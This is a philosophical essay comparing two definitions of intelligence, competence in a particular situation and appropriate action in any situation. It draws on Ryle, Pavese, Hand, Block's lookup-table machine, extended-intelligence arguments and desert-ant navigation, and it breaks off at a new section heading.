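# Intelligence as competence in a particular situation and as appropriate action in any situation

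## What the two definitions say

People credit one another, many animals and some machines with intelligence when they reason, learn, plan or solve problems well. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compared six leading definitions, including performance on IQ tests, adaptation to an environment and the ability to predict, and reported that no definition is widely accepted yet.

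Many of these definitions tie intelligence to appropriate action, which can be understood in two ways. Intelligence can be the competence to act appropriately in a particular situation, so a person may have it when playing chess but lack it when cooking. We call this situation-specific competence. Intelligence can also be the capacity to act appropriately in any situation, which we call strong intelligence.

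The two definitions have no standard source, though the contrast between them appears under various names. Barack and Jaegle draw a similar distinction in *Extended Intelligence* (2022). They hold that intelligence makes sense only relative to particular tasks, and oppose this to the idea of artificial general intelligence, which in the limit means an agent that does well on any task.

The two definitions differ only in the range of situations they cover. Situation-specific competence means that an agent reliably acts appropriately in one particular situation, and it implies nothing about other situations. Strong intelligence means that the agent does so in every situation. An examiner can settle a claim of situation-specific competence with a finite test, but no finite test can establish strong intelligence, because untested situations always remain. A single situation in which the agent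 reliably fails is enough to refute a claim of strong intelligence.

Strong intelligence entails competence in each situation, so the definitions do not contradict each other. Two people could agree on everything an agent can and cannot do and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Chen recounts a similar dispute over "probability". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap concluded that some scholars were trying to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, others the long-run relative frequency of an event, and that no wider concept covered both. The two senses of "intelligence" are probably closer than that, since they differ only in range, but Carnap's advice to ask which definition serves better, and for what purpose, still applies.

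### Agents, situations and goals

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything one can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program takes in and puts out strings of bits. The definition is deliberately broad, and includes even a clock, which moves its hands but senses nothing.

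An environment is whatever an agent interacts with over time, and it may include other agents, as the textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* notes. A situation is the circumstances in which the agent has to act at a given time, including what it can perceive and do. For a taxi driver, the environment is the streets of a city, and one situation is a wet junction at night with a cyclist on the left. According to *Universal Intelligence* (2007), practically all proposed definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an "environment, problem or situation". The distinction matters here because competence in an environment means competence across all the situations that the environment produces.

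A goal is what the agent's actions are supposed to bring about, whether or not the agent has any representation of it. Russell and Norvig let outside observers set the performance measure, and they warn that the choice matters. If a cleaning robot is judged by how much dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, it can score well by bringing in a load of dirt every morning and cleaning it up.

Competence implies reliability. In *The concept of intelligence*, Hand (2007) says that people have a competence when they have reached a certain level of achievement in an activity, so that they can perform it well or correctly on demand. This makes the phrase "a particular situation" slightly difficult, because a situation in the strict sense happens only once, and nobody can be reliable at something that happens once. The definition has to mean either a situation described loosely enough to recur or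 a kind of situation.

Kinds of situation can be narrow (rook endings) or broad (board games), and most published definitions fall between covering one particular situation and covering any situation. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Anne Anastasi refers to what a person needs within a particular culture, David Fogel to "a range of environments", and Peter Voss to "the ability to learn anything". Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) shifts the emphasis from skill to the ability to acquire it.

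### Three readings of "appropriate"

Both definitions depend on the word "appropriate", which people use in at least three ways. Farrell, writing about the assessment of intelligence, notes debate over what it means to respond appropriately to a situation. Three of the eighteen definitions from AI researchers in Legg and Hutter's collection contain the word, and those three do not obviously agree.

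"Appropriate" can mean successful, so that an action is appropriate if it actually serves the agent's goal. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon calls something close to this "substantive rationality". His example in *From substantive to procedural rationality* is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and requirements determine the correct answer, and it doesn't matter how anyone arrives at it.

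"Appropriate" can also mean reasonable, given what the agent can know. In an example from Russell and Norvig, a man sees an old friend across an empty street and starts to cross, but a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet kills him. He failed, but he did nothing irrational. An action can also succeed without being reasonable. Simon describes experiments in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% X's and 30% O's. Guessing X every time is right 70% of the time. Almost everyone instead looked for a pattern and guessed O about three times in ten, which lowered their accuracy to 58%. Some of those O guesses were correct, but all of them were unreasonable for a person who knew the odds.

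What counts as reasonable also depends on how much thinking an agent can do. An agent looking for the shortest route through a long list of cities may know all the distances, but there are too many possible routes for any computer to check. Simon concludes that the sensible standard for such problems is an efficient procedure for finding good routes. The computer scientist John McCarthy makes a related distinction in a short note, *Defining intelligence* (1983). He describes an intelligent entity as one that is good at understanding the situation in which it has to act. Successful action may demonstrate that understanding, but it is not the same thing.

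Finally, "appropriate" can mean correct by the norms of a practice or community. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way. Communities prescribe and forbid conduct, speech and dress. What they prescribe varies with the context and is often arbitrary, and nobody can state some of these norms as rules, such as how close to stand when talking to someone. If a salesman's lie closes the sale, he has succeeded, and the lie may even have been a reasonable means to his end if he had good grounds to expect that nobody would find out. But it was still wrong by the norms of honest trade.

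The choice between these readings seldom matters much for situation-specific competence, because a surgeon who operates well will usually count as competent under all of them. But it matters a great deal for strong intelligence. If "appropriate" means "successful", the falling cargo door is already a serious problem, because an agent that can neither foresee nor survive it cannot succeed, however well it thinks.

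If appropriate means reasonable, the definition may instead be too easy to satisfy. Russell and Norvig observe that a clock flown from California to Australia will show the wrong time, but that nobody blames it because it cannot perceive the move. By that standard, the clock acts reasonably in every situation it is in, so it has strong intelligence. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the definition has to set a minimum for what the agent can perceive, remember and do.

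If "appropriate" means correct by a community's norms, some situations will have no applicable norms, and in others two communities' norms will conflict. The strong definition can't be used to determine which actions are appropriate in those situations until someone adds another standard.

### A system for every situation, and one system for all of them

Even if every situation has some system that can handle it, there may be no single system that can handle every situation. Three simple programs and four requests can serve as an example. Each program takes and returns typed text, so all three face the same situations, even if a situation includes what the program can perceive and do.

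| | Suggest a good move in this chess position | Put "the bill, please" into French | Split a bill of 84 euros four ways | Convert 30 euros to dollars at a stated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | competent | not competent | not competent | not competent |
| Phrasebook program | not competent | competent | not competent | not competent |
| Calculator program | not competent | not competent | competent | competent |

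Every column contains a competent system, but no system is competent in every column. In symbols, "for every s there is an a such that C(a, s)" can be true while "there is an a such that C(a, s) for every s" is false. The reverse cannot happen, since a system that handled everything would be competent in every column. A list of narrow successes by different systems, however long, is therefore not evidence that any single system is strongly intelligent.

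A single phone with all three programs would be competent in all four situations, as long as something chose the right program for each request. If the phone's owner chooses, part of the competence is the owner's. If another program chooses, it has a competence that none of the original three had, the ability to tell one kind of situation from another. The phone still couldn't handle a fifth kind of request, such as whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

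René Descartes made a similar argument in 1637, in part five of the *Discourse on the Method*. He proposed conversation and breadth of action as two tests for telling a machine in the form of a human body from a real person. On the second test, he thought a machine might do several things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, showing that it did not act from knowledge. He argued that reason is a universal instrument that serves in all sorts of circumstances, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each action. He thought it practically impossible for one machine to hold enough arrangements to act in all the events of life as reason makes people act.

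The argument is partly about how many arrangements a machine would need, and estimates of that number support it for machines of the kind Descartes had in mind. Russell and Norvig consider an agent that looks up every response in a table, the closest modern equivalent to one arrangement per action, and estimate that a table for chess alone would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. They also describe a program of a few lines that computes the square root of any positive number to 15 decimal places without a table. This program does not fit Descartes's division, because its single arrangement handles an unlimited number of cases but is useless for anything except square roots. A machine can therefore be perfectly general within one kind of situation. This does not settle whether a machine can be general across all kinds, or whether human reason is, as Descartes assumed.

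Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, gave a definition with a similar range, meant for machines as well as people. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that a physical symbol system (roughly, a machine that stores and transforms structures of symbols, as a general-purpose computer does) has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". By this they meant the same scope of intelligence as is seen in human action: "in any real situation", the system can behave in ways that suit its own ends and adapt to the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

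The phrase "within some limits" could reduce "any real situation" to almost nothing, since even a calculator copes with any real situation within some (very tight) limits. The comparison with human beings makes the limits definite. Newell and Simon are therefore defining general intelligence, which is competence across a wide but bounded range, with the human range as its measure. Earlier in the paper, they measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite the variations and difficulties its environment presents. They add that when tasks are limited in scope, people can foresee those variations accurately, which makes it harder to see that computer science aims at intelligence at all. A designer's foresight also raises the question of whose intelligence is at work. Russell and Norvig imagine a clock whose maker knew that its owner would travel to Australia and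 built in the time-zone correction. The intelligence behind the clock's successful behavior seems to be the maker's.

Strong intelligence is also different from "strong AI", which is Searle's (1980) term in *Minds, brains, and programs* for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Strong intelligence concerns the range of situations in which an agent acts appropriately, regardless of what goes on inside it.

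Situation-specific competence clearly exists, since a pocket calculator has it. Whether strong intelligence exists is much less clear. Its definition may describe some possible agent, human beings, current AI systems, or nothing.

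## Intelligence as skilled action

A pocket calculator is competent at arithmetic, but few people would call it intelligent. Anyone who defines intelligence as competence in a particular situation therefore has to explain why doing one kind of thing well should count as intelligence. The best-known explanation comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to call people "shrewd" or "prudent" is to credit them with the ability to do certain sorts of things, and to call them "silly" is to charge them with an inability. These words don't describe how many truths a person knows, since a well-informed person can still be silly.

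### Acting well without theorising first

For Ryle, "intelligently" describes how somebody does something, much as "keenly" does. He imagines a foreigner at a cricket match who can see which players bowl, bat and field, and asks who supplies the team spirit. No single player does, because team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do everything else, and a man who bowls keenly is not doing two things. Ryle uses the example to attack the idea that the mind is a hidden extra thing alongside the body, but it also fits his account of intelligence. A boxer shows his cleverness in how he lands and parries blows, so one who plans brilliantly but fights badly is a poor boxer, though he may be a good critic of boxing.

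Ryle rejected what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that an action is intelligent only because the agent first considers some relevant truth or rule. His main objection, which Bengson and Moffett reconstruct in detail in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, is that this view leads to a regress. Suppose a chess player's move is intelligent because she first considered a suitable rule. People can consider rules well or badly, and if she had thought of a cooking recipe instead, her thinking would have been silly. So she must have done her considering intelligently. According to the legend, that requires an earlier act of considering, which requires another before it, without end. Nobody could complete such a series, so nobody could ever act intelligently. But people do, so at least some intelligent acts do not get their intelligence from earlier intelligent thinking. Ryle concluded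 that theorising is one practice among many, and that people can do it intelligently or stupidly like any other.

He also gave a simpler argument, again about chess. A strong player might tell a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent could memorise them all, recite them on demand, and still play stupidly.

Bengson and Moffett show how an intellectualist can escape the regress by rejecting a premise it needs, that a person must consider the rule intelligently. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door. She acts on her knowledge that this opens the door, but automatically, without putting the thought into words. If knowledge can guide action in this way, the regress never starts. The regress argument therefore doesn't show that skill is independent of knowing truths. (Recent philosophers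 have argued at length about that question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that they have misappropriated, if not misunderstood, Ryle.) The regress argument does rule out the view that every intelligent action needs a separate, intelligent act of theorising before it, which is all that the case for the situation-specific definition needs.

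Ryle still has to distinguish skill from luck and mere habit, which can produce the same movements. He says that a skill comes from practice rather than drill, that its owner can go on improving it, and that it shows itself in many different ways. Pavese, in *Intelligence Socialism*, quotes Ryle's example of a soldier who hits the bull's-eye. If he hit it by skill, he can hit it again or come close when the wind strengthens, the range changes and the target moves. So even competence at one kind of thing has to cover a good deal of variation, though the soldier's skill may be of no use to him off the rifle range.

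Pavese reports that Ryle went further in a 1974 paper, giving each sphere of activity its own kind of intelligence and finding it barely meaningful to ask what intelligence is in general. Hand finds the same view in the 1949 book. Ryle compared asking how much intelligence someone has with asking how much efficiency there is in British Railways. One can compare this year's punctuality or accident rate with last year's, or with the Belgian figures, but these don't add up to a stock of efficiency. The comparison is useful but limited. If railways that ran on time also tended to have few accidents and legible timetables, a single figure for efficiency would be informative, even without any stock for it to measure. Whether human abilities correlate in this way is an empirical question, which psychologists investigate through the g factor.

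### Whether every skill counts

Pavese defends what she calls "intelligence socialism", the view that every skilled action is intelligent simply because it is skilled. Her opponents, the "elitists", reserve intelligence, or at least its higher forms, for theoretical and intellectual skills such as mathematics and chess. She uses "skill" to mean an ability in an area of learned expertise, so carpentry and gymnastics are skills but moving one's thumb is not.

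Her first argument starts from an account of intelligent behavior that many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept. Behavior is intelligent if it serves the agent's goals, changes appropriately when circumstances change, and changes appropriately in the light of experience. Bodily skills meet all three conditions. A high jumper has a bar to clear. Mountain bikers adapt quickly to new bikes and routes, and the more skilled a potter is, the more likely she is to succeed with new shapes and techniques. As for learning, Crossman reported in 1959 that workers who had rolled more than ten million cigars over seven years were still getting faster. (The cigar rollers are a slightly awkward example, because Pavese elsewhere treats assembly-line work as too repetitive to be intelligent.)

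An elitist might accept all of this but object that it sets the bar too low, because it concerns only outward behavior. Pavese replies with David Hume's principle that similar effects have similar causes. If footballers and mathematicians both act in goal-directed, flexible and adaptive ways, similar mental processes probably produce their actions, and there is no principled difference in intelligence between the two kinds of skill.

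The strength of this argument depends on how similar the effects are. "Flexible" is a very general description, and things that share a general description can have quite different causes. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo thinks it very plausible that diverse mechanisms produce intelligence across animals and machines. Pavese applies the principle only to human beings, which is safer because footballers and mathematicians at least have the same kind of brain. Even then it gives only a presumption, and she accepts that her case is inductive.

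She therefore adds more direct evidence about what goes on in bodily skills. Dick Fosbury could not clear the qualifying height for high-school competitions in 1963. Over the next five years he reasoned his way to a new technique, going over the bar backwards, and he won at the 1968 Olympics. One obvious objection is that Fosbury did his thinking before he jumped. Pavese answers that athletes constantly meet problems they could not have planned for, such as a new opponent on an unfamiliar surface in unusual weather, and that only conscious thinking is flexible enough to deal with them. This is probably the most disputable step in her case. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed that bodily skills are intelligent but took nearly the opposite view of how they work. He cited a chess grandmaster who, under extreme time pressure, sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the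 position. The same can presumably happen in sports such as tennis.

Pavese's view differs from Ryle's. She points out that a socialist need not believe in many separate intelligences, and may hold instead that a single general intelligence shows itself equally in every skill. Her argument from similar causes even slightly supports this alternative, because we would expect football and mathematics to have common causes if people had one general capacity. So if her case succeeds, it shows that competence in a particular activity is enough for an action to be intelligent, but not that intelligence is never anything more than such competence.

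### The ordinary word and the intelligent footballer

Hand thinks that Ryle and his followers have misdescribed the concept of intelligence. If someone is competent, one can always ask what she is competent at, but it would be odd to ask what an intelligent person is intelligent at. Competence isn't sufficient for intelligence, because a person may become competent only after an abnormally long period of instruction. It isn't necessary either, since a child's first attempts at calculus can show extraordinary intelligence before she properly understands it. And if intelligence were competence, then stupidity would be the lack of competence, and everyone who had never learned chess would be stupid at chess.

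The philosopher John White tried to deal with this last problem by treating stupidity as failure to use a competence one has. Hand replies that this explains stupid decisions but not stupid people.

Hand himself defines intelligence as an aptitude for theorising. An aptitude is how easily a person acquires a competence, so teachers can judge it by watching pupils learn, but a single test cannot measure it. He uses "theorising" very broadly, to cover making, judging and applying anything from plans and excuses to explanations and equations. On his account, intelligent people learn easily across the whole range of activities in which theorising is central, as musical people quickly pick up one instrument after another. Hand admits that some people have a talent for history and none for mathematics, and thinks there is no correct answer to how intelligent they are. His evidence that anyone has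 the general aptitude is everyday experience of schools, which is suggestive but weak.

If Hand is right, "intelligence" in its ordinary sense fits neither definition. It applies to more than one kind of situation but far from all of them, and it describes how quickly people learn rather than how well they act.

Pavese responds to the suggestion that she and Hand are only arguing about a word. She grants that "intelligence" comes from the Latin for "to understand" and that one could reserve it for intellectual skills. But she argues that if the same sorts of cognitive structure underlie all skills, this restriction is arbitrary, and the wider use picks out a more natural kind. She also thinks the choice matters morally, because people value intelligence, and an arbitrary line would lead them to undervalue those whose skills fall outside it. This is a reasonable argument for changing how people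 use the word, but Hand was describing how they already use it, so they could both be right. Her argument also doesn't affect his distinction between aptitude and competence. Pavese would count someone who became an expert carpenter very slowly as intelligent, and Hand could accept everything she says about carpentry and still ask how long that person took to learn it.

Pavese observes that people are generally reluctant to infer "she is intelligent" from "she is an intelligent footballer", or "she is a genius" from "she is a soccer genius", but are much more willing to infer "she is a genius" from "she is a math genius". This observation bears on both views and seems right, though she cites no survey for it.

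Ryle's account can explain why people are reluctant to infer that an intelligent footballer is an intelligent person. If her intelligence is intelligence at football, nothing follows about the rest of her life. But by the same reasoning nothing should follow about the mathematician, and Ryle can't explain why people treat her differently. Hand can, since mathematics involves a lot of theorising and football involves less, but he can't easily explain the reluctance about the footballer. He allows two natural readings of "he is an intelligent footballer". It may mean that he is a footballer who is also intelligent, just as a bald footballer is a footballer who is also bald. Or it may mean that he plays intelligently, as another man plays generously, which Hand takes to describe how a general quality of mind affects his game. On either reading he is an intelligent person, so people ought to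 accept the inference. Their reluctance suggests that they hear the phrase as Ryle did, as being about football only, and Hand says that no such reading exists.

Pavese attributes the whole pattern to elitism. That could be true, but it leaves open which inference people are getting wrong. They should reject the inference about the mathematician as well if each skill has its own intelligence, but accept both inferences if one general intelligence lies behind every skill. What people are inclined to say can't settle this. It would help more to know whether being good at mathematics improves a person's other abilities more than being good at football does, which is the kind of question that experiments on transfer address.

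### Luck, rote and the lookup table

Appropriate action is poor evidence of intelligence if it comes from luck or rote. Ryle's example of the soldier shows how to detect both. A soldier who hit the target by luck won't keep hitting it when the wind changes, and someone who learned responses by rote won't know what to do when those responses don't cover the situation. But the test for rote works only if the learner eventually runs out of responses, and in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that never runs out.

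As Coelho Mollo describes it, Block's machine consists of a giant table or branching tree, which contains a sensible response to any possible input, and a simple search procedure for finding the right entry. Nobody could tell its behavior from a human's. Block thought the machine was clearly not intelligent, and concluded that behavioral definitions of intelligence are mistaken.

The machine can even seem to learn, because each response in a branching tree can depend on everything that has happened so far. If a woman says her name is Anna, the search moves to a branch where later replies use it, although nothing in the machine resembles remembering the name. Pavese concedes that such a machine might well meet her three conditions for intelligent behavior.

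She and Coelho Mollo both reply that the laws of nature make the machine impossible. Its table would have to cover much more than chess, and Russell and Norvig estimated that chess alone would take 35¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Pavese needs her principle about similar causes to hold only under the actual laws of nature, so an impossible machine is not a counterexample to it.

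This reply does not protect the situation-specific definition, because tables for narrow situations can be small. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand possible positions, and it is easy to write a program that stores a good move for each one. The program never loses, so it always acts appropriately. A defender of the definition can either call it intelligent, which most people would find absurd, or require more than reliable appropriate action. Ryle and Pavese both require a skill to be learned and open to improvement. That excludes the program, but it also means that competence in a situation is not enough for intelligence.

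Block's machine is just as much of a problem for the strong definition. Widening the range of situations does not exclude the machine, even though rote learning usually fails when the range widens, because the table already holds a sensible response to every possible input. The machine therefore acts appropriately in every situation it can meet, and this makes it strongly intelligent, since the definition concerns only the range of situations and not how the agent arrives at its actions. If the inputs could continue forever, the table would need to be infinite, which would make the machine even less feasible to build, but it would still meet the definition. A defender of strong intelligence also can't easily object that the machine is impossible, because it is an open question whether any strongly intelligent agent is possible.

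A defender of either definition could exclude the machine by adding a condition on how the agent produces its actions, for example that it must work them out rather than retrieve them. But it would be hard to state the condition without also excluding an experienced doctor who recognises a disease at a glance.

Coelho Mollo tries to avoid the problem by offering what he calls an operational characterisation instead of a definition. It is a list of signs by which scientists can recognise intelligence in animals, people and machines without assuming anything about their internal workings. On this account, an intelligent system behaves often enough in ways that are general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive. The phrase "often enough" excludes a few successes that coincidence would explain better. He responds to the example of Block's machine by arguing that a list of signs can be useful even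 if it fails in contrived cases. The list also fails for people with locked-in syndrome, who may be intelligent but cannot move, yet nobody concludes from this that behavior is a bad guide in general.

This is a sensible answer for a scientist who has to decide which real animals or machines to study. But if behavior is only a sign of intelligence, Block may be right about what intelligence is, and the answer does not support the two definitions under discussion, which are meant to define intelligence and not just to identify signs of it. Coelho Mollo suggests that internal representations that a system can store, reuse and combine in new ways may partly explain the behavior of highly general and flexible systems. This would distinguish Block's machine, which only looks up finished responses in a table, from a system that handles new situations by combining what it knows. But he presents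 it as a partial explanation of some kinds of intelligence, not as a requirement for all of them.

His account also gives less support to the situation-specific definition than Pavese's does, although the two are similar. She treats generality as one kind of flexibility, so a tennis player who adapts to clay, grass and cement can count as acting intelligently based on her tennis alone. Coelho Mollo lists generality separately, and says that a system that behaves appropriately in only one kind of task, such as recognising objects in different scenes, is not general enough. He is willing to call the choices of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo rational within their games, but he does not count either system as intelligent. He leaves researchers to decide how many kinds of task would be enough, according to what proves useful in their work.

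## Intelligence as fit between an agent and its environment

The same person or ant can be competent in one environment and helpless in another. Ecological accounts therefore treat intelligence as a fit between an agent and its environment, whereas Ryle treated a skill as something that belongs to the person who has it. The ecological view gives a further reason to define intelligence as competence in particular situations.

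### Otto, Notto and Wotto

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. They argue that this disposition belongs to an "agent-in-context", a system that includes the agent and parts of its surroundings, such as tools, other agents or the layout of a city.

Their main example adapts a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In it, three men have Alzheimer's disease. Otto walks from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan. He is slow and takes many wrong turns, but he gets there because the regular street grid limits where he can go. Notto makes the same kind of trip efficiently using a notebook. Wotto loses his phone on a hike in the woods and cannot find his way back to his car, because the woods have no grid and no cues he can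 use. The three differ mainly in their surroundings, so Barack and Jaegle think it is a mistake to credit the ability to navigate to the man alone. They compare this ability to that of a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light any bulb screwed into the socket, but only when all three work together.

One objection is that a disposition can depend on something outside its owner. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle call this problem "profound" and propose that something outside the agent belongs to the intelligent system only if it is specific to a type of task. Otto needs oxygen for navigation, tennis and mathematics, so oxygen is only a background condition, whereas the street grid helps him specifically to navigate.

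They do not claim that this rule settles every case, and it seems to give the wrong answer for an important one, language. Language helps people with almost every type of task, so the rule would make it a background condition like oxygen, but they use language as an example of the context that makes human beings intelligent.

The situation-specific definition requires only that Otto is competent in Manhattan and Wotto is not competent in the woods, so it doesn't need the rule. The range of Otto's competence is much the same whether we say that "Otto-in-Manhattan" is intelligent or that Otto is intelligent in Manhattan.

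### What follows from dependence on context

Barack and Jaegle infer that intelligence depends on context, is tied to particular tasks, and cannot be measured on a common scale across agents. Each claim needs its own argument, and some of the arguments are better than others.

A thought experiment about the context-boundness of intelligence compares Fred, the best maker of stone axes of his era, with George, who lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated factory. George produces far better tools with much less effort, and he would beat Fred on any modern aptitude test. Fred might not overtake George even if both grew up in George's world, because he owed his success partly to his family's status and his willingness to obey a master for years, which might not help him there.

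The example shows that output is a poor guide to what a person contributes. It does not show that anyone's competence is narrow, because agents differ in how much change in context they can cope with, and only observation can determine how much a particular agent can handle.

Barack and Jaegle consider the worry that every change of context, however small, creates a new agent-in-context, and so a new bearer of intelligence, which would mean that nobody could compare Otto in the morning with Otto in the evening. They answer that some changes leave an agent-in-context the same and others replace it with a new one, just as different values of x and y can lie on the same line, y = mx + b, but a different m or b gives a different line. They decline to say which features of a context can change without creating a new agent-in-context. If nearly all of them can, a single agent-in-context could cover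 an enormous range of situations, and its intelligence would hardly be bound to a context.

The argument that intelligence is tied to particular tasks starts from the point that a change of context can change the task. For example, a mathematics exam requires different operations with a calculator than without one. But a student may pass both exams because she understands mathematics, so different tasks don't necessarily require different abilities. A better argument is that agents with limited memory and processing power adapt to the problems they actually meet. This is a good reason to expect specialisation, though we can't tell from it how much to expect.

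Barack and Jaegle also argue that a set of tests for general intelligence defines one specific task: getting the highest total score on that set. This is a fair warning about what test scores can show. But by the same reasoning, "act appropriately in any situation whatever" is also one specific task. If even unlimited competence counts as task-particular, the label applies to every kind of competence, including strong intelligence, and can't distinguish between them.

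To show incommensurability, they compare two agents on two tests. A scores 1.0 on the first test and 0 on the second, while B scores 0.5 on both. If the first test has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, A's total is w and B's is always 0.5, so A wins when w is more than 0.5, loses when it is less, and ties when it is equal. The scores don't determine w, so there is no neutral answer to which agent is more intelligent.

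This argument works for A and B, but not for every pair. Suppose a third agent, C, scores 0.4 on the first test and 0.3 on the second. B beats C whatever the weights are. So only some pairs of agents are incomparable, which is a weaker result than incommensurability. Barack and Jaegle themselves say that Otto would be more intelligent with a notebook than without one, given some measure of navigation.

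They conclude that a truly general artificial intelligence is incoherent unless someone qualifies what "general" means. Their arguments do support asking anyone who calls an agent general to say which situations they mean and how much each one counts. But an agent that did well in every situation would do well under any weighting, so the problem of choosing weights is no objection to strong intelligence as such.

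### Ants, wasps and their niches

*Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021) is an interview with Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who models infant development in machines. He says that each form of intelligence evolved to solve the problems of its own niche. Ants, dogs, birds and people face different problems, and he sees no natural way to rank their intelligence. Some animals rely on smell because they live where vision is nearly useless, and humans would do badly by their standards. He concludes that human intelligence is "not general at all".

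His example of ants living in extreme climates is less convincing than some of his others, because this ability presumably has a lot to do with their bodies. His account of the human niche also complicates his conclusion. Human culture changes constantly, so children have to keep learning new rules, and people invent new tools, including languages and mathematics. A niche like this favours agents that can handle problems their ancestors never met. An agent can therefore be adapted to one niche and still be quite general, if the niche varies enough.

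The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* has a much more specialised competence. It forages alone on the Tunisian salt pans for arthropods killed by the heat, on trips that can cover more than a kilometre, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*. Many other ants follow scent trails, but *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* explains that intense heat and evenly scattered food make trails unsuitable here. The ant instead uses path integration, which means keeping a running total of its own movements.

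The ant needs to know the direction and length of each stretch it walks. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* lists the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind as sources of direction. The ant estimates distance from its steps and from the apparent movement of its surroundings as it walks. If it walks a distance d in direction θ, measured from east, it has moved d cos θ to the east and d sin θ to the north. Adding up these amounts over the whole trip gives its position relative to the nest, and reversing the signs gives the way home:

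home vector = (−Σ d cos θ, −Σ d sin θ)

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north before it finds food. Its home vector is (−30, −40), so the nest is 50 metres away, about 37 degrees west of south, and the ant can walk straight there. The same calculation works for a trip with hundreds of turns, so the ant can get home from places it has never visited before.

Small errors add up. If the ant walks home 5 degrees off course, it will miss the nest by more than 4 metres, and the entrance is often hard to see. It can correct for this with visual cues and with a plume of carbon dioxide from the nest. If it still doesn't find the entrance, it searches in larger and larger loops and keeps returning to where the nest should have been. Ants that have come from further away search a wider area, which makes sense because their errors are likely to be larger.

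Path integration fails if someone carries the ant, because its running total does not include that movement. If an experimenter moves the ant in the example 20 metres east of its food, it will still walk 30 metres west and 40 metres south, then start searching 20 metres east of the nest. For *Geometrical multiscale tortuosity of desert ant walking trajectories*, researchers released homing ants in a test field, where the ants searched around the place path integration had put their goal. An ant carried 20 metres might still find its nest if it searches in wide enough loops, but one carried several hundred metres probably would not.

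A better-known example of competence that breaks down is the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual story, a wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She does this every time the experimenter moves the cricket, forty times in one report. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behavior that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

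Fred Keijzer traced the history of this anecdote in *The Sphex story* (2013) and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the repetition in 1879, also saw wasps that gave up the routine after two or three attempts and dragged the cricket straight in. Later retellings mostly omitted these wasps. The story is therefore poor evidence that digger wasps in general behave rigidly, although some of Fabre's wasps did keep repeating the routine.

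### One problem or many

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two views about what such examples mean. Realists think one universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists think there are many such processes, each of which makes sense only in its own context, and that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless. The two views are ends of a spectrum. A researcher in between might believe that intelligence is a single process but still test it one domain at a time, because no universal test is feasible yet.

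One example used to support pluralism is the desert ant, which navigates by path integration. This strategy suits a featureless desert but would work very badly in a forest, where obstacles are common and landmarks are more useful. Realists therefore seem to face a dilemma. Either no universally best strategy exists, or the best strategy depends on context, which seems to contradict the claim that it is universal.

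But a single strategy can include instructions for different contexts. A navigator could use landmarks where they exist and path integration where they don't. Desert ants do something similar when they switch to visual cues near the nest. Dependence on context is a problem for realists only if no single agent could tell the contexts apart and act accordingly.

Realists can also reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. Oldenburg and colleagues answer for the pluralists that human observers impose the description "path planning" on the ant. On this view, the ant has no such problem and only follows chemical gradients, a behavior that happened to succeed in evolution.

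This answer does not fit the desert ant, which follows a chemical plume only near the end of its journey. To explain the rest of the journey, biologists have to say that the ant keeps track of the direction and distance of its nest. The ant also starts searching if it reaches the right place and the nest isn't there. It seems fair to say that the ant has the problem of getting home, which does not require human-like thoughts about home. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, this kind of tracking, called path integration, also occurs in crabs, spiders, birds and mammals, including humans, so ants and people share some of the method as well as the problem.

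Realists still need much more than this, because a shared way of solving one problem does not show that a single capacity solves all problems. An ant's path integration might closely resemble a person's and still be useful to the ant only for navigation. Studies of general factors in animal cognition provide evidence on whether abilities in different domains are correlated.

### Whether every adaptation is intelligent

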